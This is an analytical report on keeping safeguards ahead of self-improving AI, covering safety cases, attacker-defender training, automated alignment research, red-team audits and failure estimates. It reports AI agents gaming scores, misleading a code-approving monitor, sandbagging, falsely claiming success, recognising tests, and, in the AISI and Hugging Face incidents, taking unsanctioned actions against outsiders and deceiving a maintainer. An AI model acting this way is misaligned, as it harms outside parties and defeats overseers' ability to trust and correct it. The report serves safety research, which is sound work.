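OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These runs train the most capable models by rewarding attempts that score well. The requirement would put an approval step well before a model's release. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

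*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, explains how the process would work. The training team must show how it will avoid rewarding bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor what it does. Another employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The reviewers include a senior research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected training.

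OpenAI would also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to the alert in June and decided that the evaluation could continue. An August rule seems stronger because it requires the people who want to continue to justify doing so. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause activity that has probably crossed a critical security boundary unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

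The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. They also give the vetoes to senior managers, some of whom have a strong interest in seeing the training finish. The blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to board members and technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to do something harmful as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. Counting blocked attempts would be especially useful to approvers, because if safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts, a company that counts only the successful ones knows very little about how often the model tries.

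By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases.

### What researchers have not tested

Most of these steps come from ordinary software and safety engineering, and there is little evidence about how well they work together when the system keeps changing itself. In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that reuse their own improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints hold and people can still intervene effectively. A company needs evidence of all three in the same system. It would learn little from separate studies that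 each showed one of them in a different system.

Pu and colleagues also note a lack of evidence that repairs last in successor systems. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, one agent passed on an insecure habit that came from an instruction to skip the check that confirms a website's identity. Replacing the corrupted tests was not enough to remove the habit.

Pu and colleagues suggest an experiment to help an approver decide about a new update procedure. Researchers would make two copies of the same saved version, then continue updating one with the old procedure and the other with the new one, on equal budgets. They could then compare the copies' abilities, their violations of safety rules and how well people could correct them. The experiment would take time because both copies would have to go through enough updates for slow effects to appear.

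### If competitors skip approval

A company that follows this process will be slower than one that doesn't. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and its tighter research security has caused significant delays. The delays probably matter more than the added cost. If approval takes a month, a rival that skips it could make its software about 19% more efficient in that time at today's pace of progress, and more than five times as efficient at ten times that pace.

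The company can reduce the delay by matching the checks to the type of change. Gong and colleagues want stronger safeguards for updates that affect shared components or spread to many successors, and lighter ones for isolated changes. If 95 of every 100 changes need only an hour of automated tests and the other five need ten days of human review, the average wait is about 13 hours. But those five are likely to include new evaluators and update procedures, which could speed up the loop the most, so a company racing its competitors would have a strong reason to classify them as routine.

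Companies have a commercial interest in some checks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has much less to gain from rejecting a version that customers like but that might harm outsiders or weaken the safety of its successors.

Common rules could help by imposing similar delays on every company. In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards for measuring AI capabilities, risks and safeguards. But OpenAI does not intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law, so a company could still skip approval if its government allowed it.

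## Safeguards that are improved along with the systems

An approval process depends on tests and monitors that people designed for earlier systems. For example, a monitor might flag agents that bypass a permission check. A later agent might get the same access by persuading an employee to grant it, and the monitor would not flag this. The monitor still detects bypasses as well as before, but it covers less of what the system can do. Safeguards also go out of date when models learn to recognise a test, or when their work becomes too complex for the old checker to follow.

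Co-evolving safeguards are meant to solve this problem. A company would keep revising its tests, monitors and defences as its systems changed, with help from those systems. If better AI speeds up AI development, it might also help find and fix faults faster.

### What the proposals claim

Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion "currently ill-advised" but describe several safeguards for one. Developers could, for example, limit the models' hacking skills or intervene on their internal activity to make them more honest. They could also cut the data centre's connections to the outside world and withhold information that would help a model plan against its developers. Lie detectors could look for signs of deception inside the models, and AI systems could inspect each other's code and forecast whether the safeguards would fail in the next round of progress. People would review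 the results as a final safeguard, although thorough review would slow the process to human speed.

Because the population of AI researchers would change rapidly, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the safeguards would have to improve rapidly too, and that AI systems would need to research how to improve them. They describe this as something a recursion would require, but don't explain how the upgrading would work or claim that it would make a recursion safe.

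They expect every safeguard to have gaps, so they recommend several layers. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 5% get through, or 50 times as many. A fourth monitor with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would miss the same 5%.

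Because competition discourages spending on safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues think a low tolerance for risk may be the only thing that keeps recursive self-improvement from advancing faster than its safety checks. They point to the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. By the 3/n rule, establishing a failure rate that low through testing alone would take a million trials without a failure. The Manhattan Project's scientists could instead calculate the risk from physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

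A position paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory makes co-evolution its central principle. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, compare safety to an immune system, which gets stronger through repeated contact with disease. They also offer a short proof that a system can remain safe through any number of upgrades. Let Aₜ be the system at step t, and let M be the set of systems that meet a precise definition of safety. The proof makes two assumptions:

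1. At some step, developers can build a system that is in M.
2. If Aₜ is in M, a co-evolutionary process can produce an Aₜ₊₁ that is also in M.

It follows that every later system is in M. The logic is valid, but almost all the disagreement is about the second assumption. Sun and colleagues don't show that such a process exists, and they report no experiments.

The definition of M matters too. If it requires only that an agent never bypass a permission check, an agent that talks an employee into granting access is still in M. Sun and colleagues accept that AI systems will inevitably meet risks that their safeguards don't cover. They propose halting the system, revising the definition of safety and rebuilding from trusted earlier versions. This is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover it, and it works only if people notice the problem while they can still halt the system. As they point out,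 biological systems can tolerate individual failures, but an advanced AI system might cause irreversible harm the first time it fails.

Sun and colleagues also adopt their laboratory's "AI-45° Law", a recommendation that safety and capability rise together along a diagonal line on a graph. It is hard to apply because a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 60 come from different tests, and changing how either test is scored would move a company above or below the line. Time is a better common scale because we can compare how long a company takes to repair a failure with how often new failures appear.

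### Training an attacker and a defender together

One way to keep defences up to date is to train a model to attack them. Sun and colleagues call their version a "safety wind tunnel". An attacking model writes inputs designed to make the system misbehave, and a verifier, which could be a set of rules, another model or a formal checker, checks whether the responses are unsafe. The developers then train the system on the failures. A small, fast filter learns to block the specific attack, while a larger model learns more slowly from many attacks and should become better at handling new ones. The attacking model also learns from its own results and from real-world attacks before the next round.

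The obvious risk is that the attacker and defender specialise against each other. For example, the attacker might learn that role-playing stories work well and produce little else. The defender learns to refuse these, so the attacker switches to requests in obscure languages. By the time the defender has learned to refuse those, it may have become worse at refusing the stories. The two models can keep beating each other in this way without the system becoming safer overall.

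These invented results show what that could look like:

| Round | Attacker's success before the defender trains | Attacker's success afterwards | Success of attacks from outside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| 3 | 15% | 3% | 27% |

The last column shows that the defences barely improved against anyone except the attacker in the loop. A company that saw only the middle two columns would think they had improved enormously.

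The best reply is to vary the attacks more and keep some of them out of training. Developers can save every earlier attacker and test each new defender against all of them. They can also train several attackers separately, so the defender can't adapt to a single style of attack.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that variety in the tests helps. AI agents tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The agents' score depended on three kinds of disguise: strings of text added to the end of a request, role-play, and rewording. Their best method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. When the researchers let agents optimise for only one test of a failure, the improvement did not generalise.

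But the attacks in that study were fixed, so we can't tell from the results how the defences would perform against an attacker that kept learning. Persistence also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some AI systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. An automated attacker making 10,000 attempts an hour could reach 50,000 in five hours.

### Agents that do safety research

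Attacker–defender training improves kinds of safeguards that people have already designed. AI agents might also invent new kinds, and Anthropic has published two studies of how well they can do this.

In the April 2026 study, agents closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The problem resembles the one people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times as large as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The share of the gap closed, or performance gap recovered (PGR), is:

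PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a student that scores 70% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

The two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code through a forum. The agents had the advantages of starting with the researchers' code for the earlier methods and working 800 hours in total, about seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days.

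The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours.

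Tests of the agents' methods on other problems are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new mathematics and coding tasks. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they asked the larger model for its preferences in a poor way, so the agents' ideas might still work at that scale. Until that is shown, the 97% result describes success on one small problem.

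Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in safety research is moving from having ideas and running experiments to designing good evaluations. The August study by Chen and colleagues put more effort into evaluation design. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and posted their results for the others.

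The researchers scored each method on three to five safety tests and combined the results so that a method got zero overall unless it improved the results on every test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. An AI monitor read the code before each run to stop agents from using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.

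The agents' best methods closed this much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score:

| Type of failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
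| Flattery and caving in to users | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI system tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. These results are much better evidence of generalisation than the April study provided.

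The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging two and a half years in the field, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed or got to revise them, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability checks scored above zero, and one round of feedback might have changed that. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs. Yet the best agent method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

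Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate doesn't show that the same monitoring would catch agents that were.

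The experiment closest to a real improvement loop used a weaker model to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

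This is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that measured its success. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which a successor in an improvement loop would receive.

### The condition for keeping up

Faster safety research is useful only if it is fast enough. Let L be the time a safety team needs to deal with a failure:

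L = time to find it + time to fix it + time to deploy the fix

Let T be the average time between new failures. A team that handles one failure at a time completes 1/L fixes a day, while 1/T new failures appear each day. The number of open failures therefore grows by 1/T − 1/L a day whenever L is greater than T. To keep up, the team needs:

L < T

Suppose it takes nine days to find a failure, as long as OpenAI took to connect the breach of Hugging Face to its own agents. Agents then spend two days, the limit in the August study, searching for a fix, and the company needs three more days to test and deploy it. The whole process takes 14 days, so the company keeps up if a new failure appears every 20 days.

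The August agents tried about 150 methods for each kind of failure. At 30 minutes of training per method, five agents sharing the work would need 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked on a task for three days, each method would also need a three-day test, and the same search would take 150 × 3 / 5 = 90 days.

| | Failure that appears quickly | Failure that appears after three days |
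|---|---|---|
| Time to find it | 9 days | 9 days |
| Time to fix it | 2 days | 90 days |
| Time to deploy the fix | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total (L) | 14 days | 102 days |
| Time between new failures (T) | 20 days | 20 days |
| Open failures after a year | 0 or 1 | about 15 |

The company could run all 150 tests at once and finish the search in three days, but then the agents couldn't learn from earlier attempts. In one trial on flattery, agents that couldn't read each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. The trial ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Chen and colleagues worry that failures that take days to appear will slow alignment research while capability research keeps getting quick feedback.

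Even the team that keeps up has an open failure for 14 of every 20 days. Automated research mostly shortens the search for a fix, which was already short. If the agents found a fix instantly, L would fall only from 14 days to 12. Finding failures sooner would help much more, but the agents can't work on a failure that nobody has found.

If the whole loop ran ten times as fast, a new failure might appear every two days. With L still at 14 days, the company would need at least eight teams working in parallel to reduce the backlog. But each failure would still take 14 days to repair, so about seven would be open at any time. If a new version appeared every week, the company would build two more versions before it repaired a fault in the first. Extra teams can control the backlog, but L also has to be shorter than the time between versions to keep a fault out of the next one.

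Repairs can cause new failures as well. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of bad behaviour can increase another, and for this reason they rejected any change to Opus 4.8 that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. If each fix creates b new failures on average, the team has to deal with 1/T + b/L failures a day, and the condition becomes:

L < (1 − b) × T

If T is 20 days and one fix in four causes a new failure, the limit is 15 days, so a team that takes 14 days can keep up. If half of the team's fixes cause new failures, the limit falls to 10 days and the backlog grows.

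### When overseers share the same faults

These calculations assume that people can tell whether a fix has worked. The August study used a test score for this, but many safety questions have no such score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. The argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model tells us about a much larger one.

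The errors could be hard to notice because the evidence may share a flaw. Suppose people start with a 50% belief that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies then each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The probability is then:

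(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 50%) ≈ 10%

That is about 100 times higher, although every study may have been carried out correctly. More studies of the same kind would leave it at about 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Developers also train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some may be errors a human would rarely make. For instance, an agent might test a model for scheming but put the word "scheming" in the name of a file the model can read.

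Current models make many errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, so the figures are only indirect evidence about errors that go unnoticed.

A company can reduce the problem by combining overseers with different weaknesses, such as models from different developers, human experts and older versions of its own system. Sun and colleagues suggest keeping the older versions as trusted references for diagnosing new failures. The company could then measure how often the overseers fail together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of research papers and checking whether reviewers with AI assistance can find them. They also suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can mark, which would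 imitate the position of people supervising a more capable AI. Such experiments would show whether three reviewers are better than one, at least for the kinds of error the experimenters planted.

Another approach is to break a difficult judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two models argue over a claim until a person has to decide only one small point. But some of the small points will still be matters of judgement, and according to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods don't have a good way to recombine answers whose errors are related. A company might do better to base its decision on a few decisive experiments that people can examine closely, though it would still have to trust whoever chose them.

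### Does capability research gain more?

Even if automated safety research works well, automation might speed up capability research more. Bowkis and colleagues argue that capability researchers can usually measure directly what they want, so they can train a model, test it, change the training and try again. Safety researchers can't test for disasters this way, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

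Other sciences have used experiments to correct bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", an idea physicists abandoned after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Safety researchers may not get 18 years to correct a mistake, because a company might act on it sooner and deploy a dangerous model.

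To see how large the difference could be, suppose AI makes research ten times as fast wherever a computer can score the results and no faster elsewhere. If 90% of capability research and 50% of safety research can be scored in this way, Amdahl's law gives:

- Capability research: 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3 times as fast
- Safety research: 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

Capability and safety research have both sped up, but safety research has sped up less. If new failures appear in proportion to capability progress, T falls to less than a fifth of its old value, while L falls only to a little over half of its old value.

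These percentages are invented, and the real gap could be smaller. Capability research also depends on judgements that are hard to score, such as which projects should get a large share of the company's chips. The two Anthropic studies show that at least some safety problems can be turned into something agents can measure and improve. Wen and colleagues see this as a way to free human researchers for the vaguer problems that most need their judgement. If agents could take over work that now fills half of a safety team's time, the team could spend twice as much time on the rest. Wen and colleagues also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents help with problems that nobody can score directly.

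That would weaken the objection considerably, but the evidence for it is still thin. Doubling the human effort on the hardest problems is a modest gain if capability research becomes five times as fast, and applying the April study's results to a production model produced no clear improvement. Neither study measured how much the same agents would have accelerated capability research. For now, capability research seems likely to gain more than safety research, but how much more is unknown. A company that wants its safeguards to keep up can't rely on automation alone, and may have to give safety research a larger share of its staff and computing power as the loop speeds up.

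## Red teams that look for unknown failures

A safety team can repair only the failures it has found. For example, a coding agent that learns to edit the program that grades its work can still pass every test for bypassed permission checks. Gong and colleagues use this example to distinguish detection, which tracks a known failure across versions, from discovery, which looks for failures that nobody has written a test for.

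The number of unknown failures a red team finds depends on how hard it looks as well as on how dangerous the system is. A team that doubles its hours will probably find more failures in a system that hasn't changed. This makes the count harder to compare from one version to the next than the rate of a known failure, such as one that occurs in 2% of test tasks.

### Ways to search

Red teams can search for unlisted failures in several ways:

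| Method | What the searchers start with | What they do | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exploration | Access to the system or its records | Try things, read what the system did and follow up whatever looks odd | A description of a failure and how they reached it |
| Automated red team | A list of short scenarios and an AI auditor | Let the auditor turn each scenario into a long conversation and score the system's behaviour | Conversations ranked by how worrying they are |
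| Model-written tests | A second AI model and a hint about what to look for | Have the second model write many varied prompts and run them all | A large batch of answers to check for patterns |
| Novelty search | A measure of how different two behaviours are | Keep the behaviours least like anything seen before, then vary those | A wide range of behaviours, most of them harmless |
| Planted-flaw audit | A model with a flaw that only the organisers know | Use any of the other methods, then name the flaw | A success rate |

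Planted-flaw audits matter most because researchers know what there is to find. When an ordinary search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the system is sound or the search was poor. Missing a planted flaw shows that the search was poor, so researchers can use these audits to compare the other methods.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of one language model. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times per version and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary chat.

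They next gave the investigator reports from Petri, the automated audit that Anthropic used to check its agents' safety research. Petri had run 106 scenarios on each version, and the investigator could read the 50 most worrying conversations. The investigator's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It became much better at spotting models that agree with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) and much worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Most of Petri's standard scenarios are about sabotage. Investigators that read its reports questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on suspicions taken from Petri.

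The investigator did best when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for it, with a success rate of up to 58.0%. When it used the same techniques with its own prompts, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it often ignored the techniques. The improvement also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained especially strongly not to confess. Investigators succeeded with these models in only 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

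Investigators also failed when they had good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to programming competitions and their test formats, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one.

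People can be better at finding unknown failures because they notice things nobody thought to count. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI study with the research group Apollo Research, examines the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote during training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be monitoring or grading it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, because a search for words like "test" would have missed them. Once they knew what kind of reasoning to look for, they could measure how often it occurred. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, an automated filter flagged and people confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations.

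Novelty search has the least evidence to support it. Applied to the coding agent, it might record which files the agent touches and which tools it calls, then favour the tasks that produce the most unusual combinations. It could uncover the edited marking program even if nobody suspected it, but it could also turn up many harmless oddities that people would have to sort through. Gong and colleagues recommend using it alongside the other methods but give no figures for how well it works on AI systems.

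### How human investigators have done

Human teams have had mixed results with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A team of experts was given five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities by underperforming on tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits.

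After 160 person-hours, the experts had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few for a reliable success rate, but the false positives show that a red team can report problems that don't exist as well as miss real ones.

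In the same exercise, training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. A developer might therefore be able to remove this kind of underperformance without knowing which models have it. Harmless models sometimes improved too, which made improvement less useful for identifying the sandbagging models.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger audit, in which 25 human auditors with AI assistance fully identified planted flaws in AI research records only 17% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, did so 32% of the time. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no human auditor made even a partial identification. More capable AI auditors generally did better, so these rates may improve, but the systems they have to audit may improve too.

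Natural flaws could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, which a flaw that emerged gradually might not. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues trained their models to defeat the investigators, and accidental flaws might be less well hidden. AuditBench's investigators also knew that every model had a flaw, which nobody knows about a real system.

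### From a finding to a safeguard

Suppose an expert sees the coding agent edit its marking program once. The red team first has to reproduce the failure, so it needs a record of the version, the task, the tools and the evaluator. If the agent edits the program in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't do so in any of 50 new runs (0.98^50). The team would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, and might wrongly dismiss the finding if it stopped sooner. It should also try different tasks, in case something about the original task caused the behaviour.

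The team then tests saved versions, as it would after a change of evaluator, because the failure may be old. For the same reason, Gong and colleagues want companies to report the number of new discoveries separately from changes in measured risk. Otherwise a company's system would appear to become more dangerous when the company searched harder and safer when it stopped searching.

Next, the team turns the finding into a regression test, a fixed test that runs on every later version. The finding is then a listed failure, with the same weaknesses as any other. If developers also train the system on it, they should keep some of the reproduced cases out of training, as with other tests. OpenAI describes a further risk for behaviour that depends on whether a model thinks someone is watching. If a company repeatedly turns misbehaviour it catches into tests and then improves its scores on them,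 it may favour models that are better at predicting when they will be caught.

The last step is to look for related failures. An agent that edits the program that marks its work might also alter its logs, and the team can write tests for that before anyone sees it happen. The team also needs to test related versions of the agent. Pu and colleagues note that in Roesner and Kohno's experiment with corrupted tests, successors wrote insecure code even on harmless tasks they had not seen before. A team that retested only the task and version in which it first saw a failure would miss cases like this.

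### Estimating what nobody has found

A red team can use the failures it has found to estimate how much its search is still missing. Imagine that it has recorded 200 failures in one system and sorted them into kinds. Some kinds turned up dozens of times, and 12 turned up exactly once. In 1953 I. J. Good, who would later describe the intelligence explosion, published a method based on an idea of Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is:

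kinds seen exactly once / total findings = 12/200 = 6%

The reason is that a finding picked at random from the 200 has a 6% chance of being one of the 12, in which case none of the other 199 is of the same kind. The next finding is in almost the same position, but with 200 earlier findings to compare it with. Ecologists use the formula for animal species they have yet to see, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) states it formally.

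The 6% is the estimated chance that the next failure found will be of a new kind, not the share of kinds that remain unfound. It could reflect 60 unfound kinds that each account for one failure in 1,000, or 600 that each account for one in 10,000. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unfound kinds are. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a slowdown in new discoveries doesn't mean nothing is left to discover.

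With 200 findings, the estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical bound on its error. At 95% confidence, the true chance could differ from the estimate by about 36 percentage points, so it could be anything up to 42%. The error would usually be much smaller, because the bound covers even the least favourable mix of kinds. With 10,000 findings, the bound shrinks to about five points.

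The estimate depends on what the team counts as a separate kind of failure. If eight of the 12 single findings turned out to be familiar failures described in different words, only four would remain and the estimate would fall to 2%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to gaps in the coverage of machine-learning systems, treats defining the kinds as a key step. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups items by the words they share. This leaves paraphrases in separate groups, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

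The formula also assumes that every finding comes from the same system, which is a more serious problem for self-improving AI. Suppose the 200 findings come from ten versions, and the next version has a new fault that causes 20% of its failures. The chance that the next finding is new is then about 25% (20%, plus 6% of the other 80%), but the estimate would still be 6%. The team could count only findings from the newest version, but the faster the versions change, the fewer of these it would have. With only 20, the guarantee would no longer rule out any answer.

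The estimate can also be badly wrong if all the searchers think alike. It predicts only what the same kind of search would find next, and that search may miss many other failures. A thousand copies of one AI auditor might keep finding the same 30 kinds of failure until each had appeared at least twice, and the estimate would be zero. In Shenoy and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human auditor had found even partially, while people fully identified one that no AI auditor had. When the researchers pooled every human and AI report, 13 of the 33 flaws still had not been fully identified.

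Planted flaws provide a separate check. If a red team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws (60%) and 30 natural ones, and the two kinds are about equally hard to find, then there are about 50 natural flaws and 20 remain. But if the natural flaws were as hard to find as those in AuditBench's most difficult group, finding 30 would imply a total of about 135. This method works even if every searcher has the same blind spot, as long as the organisers plant some flaws there.

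### When the test itself does harm

To find out the worst that agents can do, red teams often give them hard tasks and a lot of freedom. In July 2026, agents used that freedom against outsiders while AISI was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

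This was an unlisted failure, because AISI had set out to measure hacking skill, and a general security alert revealed it. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, then combined automated scanning with expert reading to find the rest of the actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the 19 actions are not 19 independent findings and 9 in 43 is not a general failure rate.

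AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Both practices were common in such tests. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits, although agents sometimes overstepped those limits even with correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It is now restricting access, monitoring tests as they run, checking that tasks are solvable and reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

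Other evaluations that year did reach the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. AISI concludes that agents in internal research can now harm people, as can the misuse of public products. Stricter isolation would make these tests safer, but it might also make them look less like real work, which would help a model tell that it is being tested.

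### Models that recognise tests

Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research first reported in 2025 that, during one part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no alignment tests, so the model had not just learned to recognise examples it had practised on. OpenAI says more recent training runs show a similar rise in reasoning about grading and monitoring.

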